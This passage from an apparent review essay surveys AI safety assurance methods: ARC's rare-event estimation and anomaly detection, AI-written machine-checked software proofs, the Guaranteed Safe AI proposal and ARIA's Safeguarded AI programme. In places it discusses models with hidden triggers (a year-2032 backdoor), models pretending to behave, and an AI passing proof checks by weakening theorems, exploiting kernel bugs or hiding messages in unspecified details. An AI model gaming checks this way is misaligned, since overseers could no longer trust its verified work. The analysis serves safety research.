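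Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Both importance-sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation method did only slightly better than guessing a constant.

Search therefore did better, but it cannot always work. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Their experiments also covered only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens were drawn independently, a very different setting from a chatbot writing a harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*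 (2026) extends this work with new scoring rules and a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. Wu and Hilton had noted that an earlier version of this method, from computer vision, still depends on finding examples of the event.

### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 ARC has worked towards a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network design has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. If the estimator runs for as long as 1/ε² runs of the network would take, its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure, as long as the explanation isn't much longer than the list of the network's parameters. ARC first found such estimators for random mathematical problems,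 such as estimating the chance that a random point satisfies a set of random inequalities.

In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described an algorithm for simple layered neural networks like those in the aircraft system, but with random weights. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the means, variances and more complex statistical relationships of each layer's values from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. In some cases it also estimated, to within 30%, probabilities a hundred times smaller than a similar amount of sampling could detect. The program still often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for their hardware.

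This is progress on the problem of small errors, since the algorithm predicts how they typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. But the result applies to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Training creates structure that the algorithm's approximations leave out, and ARC has not yet extended the result to trained networks in general. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, which also uses random networks.

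ARC's researchers have struggled to understand even tiny trained networks. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have tried hard to understand another with 432 parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of an aircraft network, but have not succeeded. The 432-parameter network finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers found nodes that keep track of the largest number so far, and used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But they still could not calculate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by sampling. Gross and colleagues did prove bounds for a larger network, but its single attention layer had an unusually simple mechanism.

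### Can a goal be specified inside a network?

Performance on CoinRun's training levels cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right, but the two agents' weights must still differ. A full explanation of why an agent succeeds in training would include whether its choices depend on the coin's position, so it would also predict what happens when the coin moves.

For CoinRun, moving the coin and watching what happens is much easier than examining the model's internals. Internal analysis would be worthwhile when testers can't find or convincingly stage the situation that matters. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that a mechanistic explanation of good performance in training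 could be used to predict when that performance will break down, for instance because a model gives truthful answers only when its inputs look like training. ARC also hopes to train models directly to lower the estimated probability of such failures, so that training could discourage a disaster that had never occurred in any sample.

None of this requires a definition of "goal", and ARC doesn't have one in terms of weights. Its methods estimate how often the output meets a condition C when inputs come from a distribution D, and someone has to supply both C and D. Wu and Hilton suggest making D wide enough to give some probability to every input that could arise in use, and making C a catastrophe so extreme that a model could not cause it by accident. A good estimate would then support a behavioural claim broad enough to serve many of the same purposes as a claim about the model's goals. But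 a very wide D makes each dangerous input extremely rare. If convincing evidence that the year is 2032 has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under D, an estimator with an error of 10⁻¹⁵ will miss the problem.

A more direct approach would be to look for the reasons behind a model's behaviour and raise an alarm when an output looks good for a different reason than in training. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one of its researchers, says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. It also says that the most neglected part of the programme is the question of what to align a model to. Even a complete explanation might contain nothing that a person would recognise as a goal, since ARC expects explanations to be as large as the networks themselves and possibly as incomprehensible.

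A network's goal is at best a summary of its mechanism, and the mechanism is a better guide to its behaviour under new conditions. For example, saying that the network that finds the largest number has the goal of outputting that number describes nearly all of its behaviour. But this description also predicts success on lists of very small numbers, where the weights give reason to expect errors. A useful definition of a goal would have to specify when such a summary is accurate enough to rely on. Goals may better describe larger systems that plan, but this is a conjecture about networks that nobody can yet explain.

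Christiano's case for continuing depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all the regularities they have found. The second is that finding an explanation of a trained network is not much harder than training it, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He considers the work worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and because he thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

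One reason for doubt is that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be no better than testing. ARC's answer is to record structure as it forms during training, so an outside auditor with only the finished weights might be unable to use the method.

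David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, left very sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he argues that some facts have to be accepted without a deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words occur together in its training data. He asks what would prevent researchers from also accepting "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to" as a brute fact, and so missing a model that is only pretending. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the organisation now intends to explain everything inside the computation and to accept only facts about the data without explanation. These facts should be as simple as possible, whereas a claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. The reply makes the plan clearer but more demanding. ARC does not expect to test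 this part of it until it can explain trained networks on purely computational tasks.

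## Machine-checked proofs of ordinary software, written by AI

In 2026, AI systems proved properties of ordinary programs with thousands of machine instructions, whereas ARC's researchers have not managed to explain a trained network with 432 parameters. The proofs all concern conventional code, in which programmers spelled out each step, rather than learned models. They still matter for AI safety, because AI systems write a great deal of conventional code and run inside it.

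The AI systems used two proof assistants, Rocq and Lean, which are languages for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. In each, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it, so a model that invents nonsense has to try again. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof-writing one of the best applications for language models.

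Before AI, such proofs were rare because experts had to write them by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists Georges Gonthier's 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem, which took about 60,000 lines of Rocq, among the field's landmarks.

### From a random test to a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved that 239 small test programs, built from 123 open-source libraries, cannot crash on inputs under 64 MB. The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

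The test programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library, for example to the part that reads image files. A fuzzer runs this program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and produces a test record that includes any crashes.

A fuzz test already fixes what counts as an input and what counts as a failure, so the researchers could convert each one automatically into a formal statement. If P is the compiled test program and M is a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux (RISC-V is a comparatively simple type of processor), the theorem is:

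for every byte string b shorter than 64 MB, P ends normally when it runs on b in M.

A program that ends normally has not crashed, failed an assertion (a check that programmers write into their code) or used memory it isn't allowed to access (a memory-safety error). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

A toy program shows how a proof can cover them all. The program reads a whole number n from its input, stops if n is above 100, and otherwise writes zeros into the first n places of a buffer whose 100 places have the numbers 0 to 99. A counter i starts at 0. As long as i < n, the program writes a zero to place i and adds 1 to i. The proof shows that

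0 ≤ i ≤ n ≤ 100

whenever the program is about to compare i with n. This is true at the start, when i is 0. If it is true at some point and the program goes on to write a zero, then i < n ≤ 100, so place i exists. Afterwards the counter is i + 1, which is at most n, so the statement is true again. By induction the program never writes outside the buffer, whatever the input.

Suppose the programmer had typed i ≤ n instead of i < n. The program would write one zero too many, which damages memory only when n is exactly 100. A tester choosing 32-bit values of n at random would hit 100 about once in 4.3 billion tries. Real fuzzers use better search methods than this, but anyone attempting the proof gets stuck at i = n = 100 and so finds the bug.

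Claude's proofs apply the same kind of reasoning to compiled code, instruction by instruction. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Attempting the proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a common library for reading XML files. Claude prepared fixes for them. In such cases the theorem applies to the repaired program and gives no guarantee to anyone still running the old version.

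### Conditions on the no-crash theorem

This theorem still holds if the distribution of inputs shifts, but it covers only one compiled file. A new version of the library needs a new proof, and so does the old version if someone compiles it for a different chip.

Few people run the files that Claude verified. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most users have x86 or ARM processors and a different standard C library, glibc, which their programs load at startup. The proofs also exclude programs that run several threads at once. Many mistakes in source code would cause a crash on any processor, so the proofs are good evidence about the x86 versions of these libraries, even though they don't cover those versions.

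Leip's own team, from the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, has proved a theorem in Lean about a complete x86 program that includes glibc. The extra difficulty is considerable. For example, a standard text-comparison routine takes 14 instructions in the simpler RISC-V library and 316 in the version that glibc selects for the team's processor. The theorem assumes that processor model and assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, but guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in the specified way.

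"Cannot crash" is also a modest property, since an image library that always returned the wrong picture would satisfy it. Claude did prove some stronger properties, for example that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should name the property they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". He says that when proofs took years of expert work, researchers' reputations gave readers some assurance that the theorems were worth proving, and that this assurance is gone now that proofs take little work.

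### Signal's messaging code

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) aimed at a much richer specification. They used Google DeepMind's team of AI agents, also called AlphaProof Code, to prove security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. A person guides one agent in writing the specification, then other agents search for proofs. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it for the approved specification, which should keep the agents from proving an easier theorem instead.

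The proofs cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on a secret key, and the ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. They show that an attacker cannot learn the handshake key or impersonate a participant. They also show forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, which matters because a mistake in the code can defeat a sound design.

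| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test programs from 123 libraries | A test program built around libsignal |
| Property | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication |
| Processor modelled | RISC-V | AArch64 (64-bit ARM) |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
| Length of proofs | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines |

Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines, because the kernel checks them. The trusted base, which people do have to get right, includes:

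- about 26,000 lines that state the security properties and define what each AArch64 instruction does, enough to fill some 500 printed pages
- Lean's kernel
- the real processor, which has to behave as the definitions describe
- assumptions about cryptography.

The last item depends on the type of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key. A computational proof lets the attacker attempt any feasible calculation but assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Chaudhuri and colleagues use both types. Their result also covers only part of Signal. As EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out, the test program handles only one-to-one sessions and messages and leaves out the rest of libsignal.

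### How a checked proof can mislead

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check that the statement means what its author had in mind. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, has a neat example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and a careless user might write it in Lean as

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

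Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The user would eventually notice, because every attempt to prove it would fail.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a study by Cornish and colleagues of language models that translate informal mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one model the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, so the false step became a provable theorem. Cornish and colleagues found such silent corrections in all the specially trained translation models they tested, and most of all in those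 best at translating correct statements.

This weakens the case for treating a checked translation as evidence that an informal argument is right, since the translator may have fixed the argument or removed its substance. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements were valid Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Kleppmann's point that invented proofs do no harm holds only if the theorem is right. An AI agent that writes both the theorem and the proof can also pass the check by weakening the theorem.

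Reading the statement carefully is the obvious remedy, and it works well for short statements, but for others it is a large job. When the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. The post also looks at 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

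The kernel can also be at fault. Lean's had a soundness bug, and its developers published a post-mortem in August 2026. Such a bug is serious because anyone who can derive one contradiction can prove any statement. Mathematicians are unlikely to do this by accident, but an AI system that has learned to get proofs accepted by any means might do it on purpose, and nobody would notice it among millions of lines. One defence is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people. Lean's developers (2026) list versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that would go unnoticed if only one were used.

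Even a kernel with no bugs will accept a proof that rests on extra assumptions. In Lean, a user can declare a new axiom or write "sorry" in place of a missing step. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a single command lists the axioms behind a theorem. This check takes little effort, and anyone who receives an AI-written proof should run it.

Other kinds of checkers have had flaws too. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* that Anthropic asked Claude to prove that the "safe" part of the programming language Rust never touches invalid memory, a guarantee the Rust compiler is supposed to enforce. Claude instead produced dozens of counterexamples. One was a five-line program that reads memory after the computer has released it, because of a flaw that had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

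Finally, the model of the machine may be wrong. A model that assumes memory keeps its contents until the program changes them excludes "rowhammer" attacks, in which rapid access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in an adjacent row. No proof within the model can reveal the omission, so researchers have to compare the model with the real system. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean. The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. The project has accepted 4,071 functions so far, about 16% of the interpreter, and has produced 418 bug reports. The evidence that each Lean copy matches the real program still comes from tests, which could miss a rare difference, so a theorem proved about the copy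 might not hold for the real function.

### Uses for AI systems

The software that runs a language model is ordinary code, and a proof could establish that the code multiplies matrices exactly as its specification requires. But whether the model's answers are harmful depends on the numbers in those matrices, and the proof would hold for any numbers, including those of a model trained to deceive its users.

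Proofs are more useful for the code that a model writes. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it line by line. This saves the most work when the specification is much shorter than the program. A fast sorting routine may be long and intricate, but its specification only requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. As Keles points out, a user interface may have no formal specification, and people will still have to try it out. Someone other than the agent that writes the proof should approve the specification, as in AlphaProof Code.

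Developers can also verify the software around a model. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had Claude formalise the company's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes but warn that a Lean version written by Claude is Claude's interpretation of the toolkit. It may leave out an error path, for instance, and then a proof about it doesn't apply to the toolkit. Proofs about compiled code, such as those for Signal, avoid this problem.

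Suppose a model can open files only by sending requests to a small gatekeeper program. A developer could try to prove that

for every string s that the model might send, the gatekeeper opens no file outside folder F.

The theorem covers every possible s, including any that a model with a hidden goal would choose to get out. It therefore limits what the model can do without assuming anything about the model's goals, and it still holds if the developer retrains the model or replaces it with a more capable one. A statistical bound based on the model's past requests could not guarantee this.

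The theorem protects only against harms that someone can define in terms of the gatekeeper's behaviour. If the model is allowed to write to files inside F, it can put a dangerous recipe or a subtly wrong calculation there and the theorem will still hold. Ruling that out would require a formal definition of harm in the physical world, which the "guaranteed safe AI" proposal calls for.

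## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees from what a system outputs to what those outputs do in the world. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and that testing alone cannot show that it meets them. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper compares this with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

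### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The work on ACAS Xu shows why a world model is necessary. Proving that the network never advises "clear of conflict" for certain inputs requires only a description of the network, but proving that the aircraft never collide also requires a model of how aircraft fly.

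In the formal definition, the policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions from its past observations and actions. For each state s of the world and each action a, the world model m gives

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes.

The specification ψ assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. If this number is the probability of a serious accident, the verifier might have to establish that

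ψ(π, m) ≤ 10⁻⁶.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide how much risk is acceptable.

The model gives a set of distributions because the probabilities of some events are too hard to estimate. A model for a self-driving car can list everything a pedestrian might do without assigning each action a probability, and the verifier must then show that the car is safe in every case. This avoids the need for an accurate model of human behaviour, which would itself be a very advanced AI system.

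Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so entries in the same row of this table don't correspond to each other.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
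| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against scientists' own models | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for properties that are easy to formalise | Randomised tests based on templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
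| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what a finite search has missed |
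| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. On the separate scale for world models, levels 0 and 5 both lack an explicit model, level 0 because nobody has written the assumptions down and level 5 because the proof doesn't need any. A system can also combine models from different levels, such as a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

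The scales do not measure feasibility. Engineers already write world models by hand for aeroplane controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could do so accurately for an economy or an ecosystem. They suggest using language models to write such world models as programs that experts can read. Specifications also become harder to write as systems become more general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on a great many facts about the person who follows it. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

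Two of the authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had proposed a more radical version in 2023. Their "provably compliant systems" start with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory chips, that comes with physics-based proofs of correct operation and is guaranteed to reveal tampering. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems and prove each combination correct. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary software that people can verify. Applications include AI chips that work only in permitted places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

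### One DNA sequence

DNA synthesis is also one of the worked examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. An AI "bioengineering agent" checks each sequence before a machine makes it. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, poisons or other harmful substances, and to accept useful ones. For each sequence it accepts, the agent must verify that the risk of harmful uses is below a cautious limit.

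Suppose a laboratory wants an enzyme that breaks down plastic and submits a sequence for it. (The numbers are invented.) The world model cannot determine how the enzyme would behave in every organism, so it gives a range for the probability of serious harm, from 2 to 7 in ten million. The agent has to use the worst case, 7 in ten million, which is below the limit of one in a million, so the machine makes the DNA. If the range for another sequence were 2 in ten million to 3 in a hundred thousand, the agent would have to reject it, although it may well be harmless.

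After approval, a monitor compares what happens with what the world model predicted. If the two disagree, the system stops or a simpler backup takes over. A DNA synthesiser can just stop, but a car on a motorway needs a backup controller to bring it to a safe state.

### Effects whatever the goal

Verification doesn't require knowing why an AI system proposed an action. Dalrymple and colleagues say the scheme works however developers produced the AI, even if nobody can interpret its internal workings. Suppose a second AI system designs the laboratory's sequences. The same limit applies whether that system's goal is to cure diseases or to start an epidemic. Successful verification would therefore support a claim about the system's effects, but it would not reveal which goal the system had.

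The proposal rests partly on the assumption that the world is easier to describe than the network. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. If the same is true elsewhere, a readable world model may be easier to build than the kind of explanation ARC is looking for. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this may vary by domain.

The designer's goals become important again if the world model or the specification has a gap. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one harmful sequence for every million candidates. A designer with no interest in the gap will rarely propose one, but a designer that wants to do harm and can search a billion candidates can find about a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related problem, Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm well in normal use can stop doing so once a system optimises for it. A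 designer could also hide a harmful message in details that the specification ignores, since the guarantee covers only the effects that the specification includes.

### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* to answer what Ammann considers the two most substantive critiques, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

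Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal methods on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. The engineers could rule out certain faults in the program, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, which a defective transistor could still have ruined.

Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model used only to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't have to predict the temperature. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, which means that it includes everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. This is a good answer to the objection that a model must copy the world in full detail, but someone still has to establish from physics or measurement that the real temperature stays below 50.

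A simulation can be useful without being known to be sound, as Ammann's own example shows. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that the simplification has no certified bound on its error.

Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Predicting what a new virus would do to people might require simulating the human body, which has roughly 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The effects of misinformation may be even harder to model, since they depend on who reads a text and where they pass it on.

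One commenter on the essay objected that Dickson was attacking broader claims than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. One of their examples was synthesisers that cannot make "certain pathogens". The commenter is right about this example if the pathogens are on a fixed list, because proving that a machine rejects everything on the list looks feasible and doesn't require simulating bodies. Such a proof doesn't cover a new pathogen that is missing from the list. Dickson's objection does apply in full to the bioengineering agent, because its specification covers any sequence that could help to produce something harmful.

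Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This conclusion seems hasty, because an attacker can cause a disaster by predicting the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to bound the results of every plan it approves. The AI's own model might also be impossible for people to audit.

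The two sides also disagree about what counts as a guarantee. Dickson thinks advocates are promising failure rates of zero, and says rough estimates would be a much more reasonable aim. Ammann calls this a false choice. A proof can establish that two parts of a machine never run at the same time, or that the chance of overheating is at most 1%. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate would become correct with unlimited computation. The 2024 definition explicitly allows all of these, so Dickson's description is too narrow. However, even a proved bound of 1% may not hold if the model behind it is inaccurate.

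Even a good model needs data about the current state of the world. Dickson cites a project at Google that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann answers that complete data would be essential only for exact predictions, and that a model can allow for many possible starting states. This works, but the more starting states the model allows, the higher the worst-case risk, just as loose bounds on a neural network can make a true property impossible to prove. If a virus's lethality could be anything from 0 to 100%, the verifier will have to reject everything that might contain the virus.

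Dickson expects help from advanced AI to come too late. He grants that AI will get better at proving theorems, but he sees modelling and measurement as the real bottlenecks, which perhaps only superintelligent AI could remove. Ammann thinks that AI tools could soon speed up modelling too. AI has since written machine-checked proofs of ordinary software on a very large scale, which confirms their shared view that it would get better at proving theorems. But those proofs rely on models of processors, which engineers build to follow written rules. There are no such rules to copy for the human immune system, so the success with software is weak evidence about biology.

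Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, distinguishes four levels in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A property is something that should always or never be true. A specification describes what the system does, an implementation does it, and reality is what people care about. For a DNA synthesiser, the property might be that nobody can use it to start an epidemic. The specification might be that it rejects every sequence on a list, and the implementation is its software. In reality, the machine sits in a laboratory where someone may have replaced its chips. A proof that the software follows the specification does not show that the specification guarantees the property, or that the machine in the laboratory behaves as the software dictates.

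Hatfield-Dodds thinks a guarantee relative to a world model hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people studied the possible threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are an advantage because critics can challenge them and a monitor can check some of them, but they don't justify quoting the proved number as the actual risk.

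### Shift as an error in the world model

Under this proposal, distribution shift undermines a safety guarantee when it makes the world model wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them. A proof that covers all the behaviour in the world model still holds if the model includes aggressive driving, however common it becomes, but the guarantee no longer applies if the model assumes polite drivers. Engineers could let the model include any physically possible manoeuvre, but then the verifier might never be able to prove that it is safe for the car to pull out. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should expect distribution shift because powerful AI will itself create new situations.

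A small calculation shows how much model error matters. Let r be the proved limit on the risk from one proposal, p the chance that the world model is wrong about that proposal, and h the chance of harm if it is. Then

P(harm) ≤ (1 − p)r + ph.

Suppose the proof gives r = 10⁻⁶ and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong. If nothing is known about h, it could be as high as 1, and the limit becomes

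0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 ≈ 0.01.

The limit on total risk is then about 1%, ten thousand times the proved risk of one in a million. A stronger proof hardly helps, because lowering the proved risk r to one in a billion still leaves a limit of about 1%. If only one model error in a thousand leads to harm, the total risk is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, still eleven times the original proved risk.

To lower p, people have to test the world model. If they check it on randomly drawn proposals, about 300 checks without an error are enough to put p below 1% with 95% confidence. Putting it below one in a million takes about three million checks. The headline guarantee then depends on a statistical bound, which doesn't cover an AI system that looks for the model's mistakes.

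Errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. New measurements can then correct the model's estimate of the current state, but may not correct a wrong assumption about how the world works.

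Ammann describes a design that needs even shorter predictions. An advanced controller runs the system, and the verifier checks only that a simpler backup could still restore safety if it took over within the next couple of steps. This suits machines that can recover from a mistake, but not a case such as an escaped pathogen, where a monitor that detects an unexpected infection does so too late.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

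The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author, as director. The plan was to build a gatekeeper that checks an AI system's outputs against a world model, and to show its value in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. This was meant to create agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

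Much of this plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

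ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications. A mid-2026 version of its *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme was meant to offer a safer alternative to general chat access, in case developers chose not to make high-risk AI openly available, but that progress in AI had shown they would.

Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In a new statement of the programme's aims, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The statement also lists an open problem that Dickson had raised: how an outsider can tell that a proof is about the system actually in use.

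The results so far are mostly foundational. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. By September 2026, some of these projects had finished and others were still running. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved and began work with industrial partners. ARIA's published accounts of progress do not describe any deployed AI system with a guarantee about its physical effects.

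ARIA attributes the changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of the mathematics. But when it dropped the second phase of physical applications, it lost the part of the programme that would have tested Dickson's objections most directly. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested as a demonstration, needs a model of computers and attackers but not of human bodies. It also has a good precedent in an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board.

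In December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed an open call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each finished system, which may expose threats that the proofs' assumptions left out. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

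## Sampled bounds on how often a language model gives harmful answers

Evaluators can bound how often a chatbot gives harmful answers by counting its failures on randomly drawn prompts. This requires neither a model of the world nor access to the chatbot's weights. They usually turn the count into a bound with a method that the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934.

### From a count to a bound

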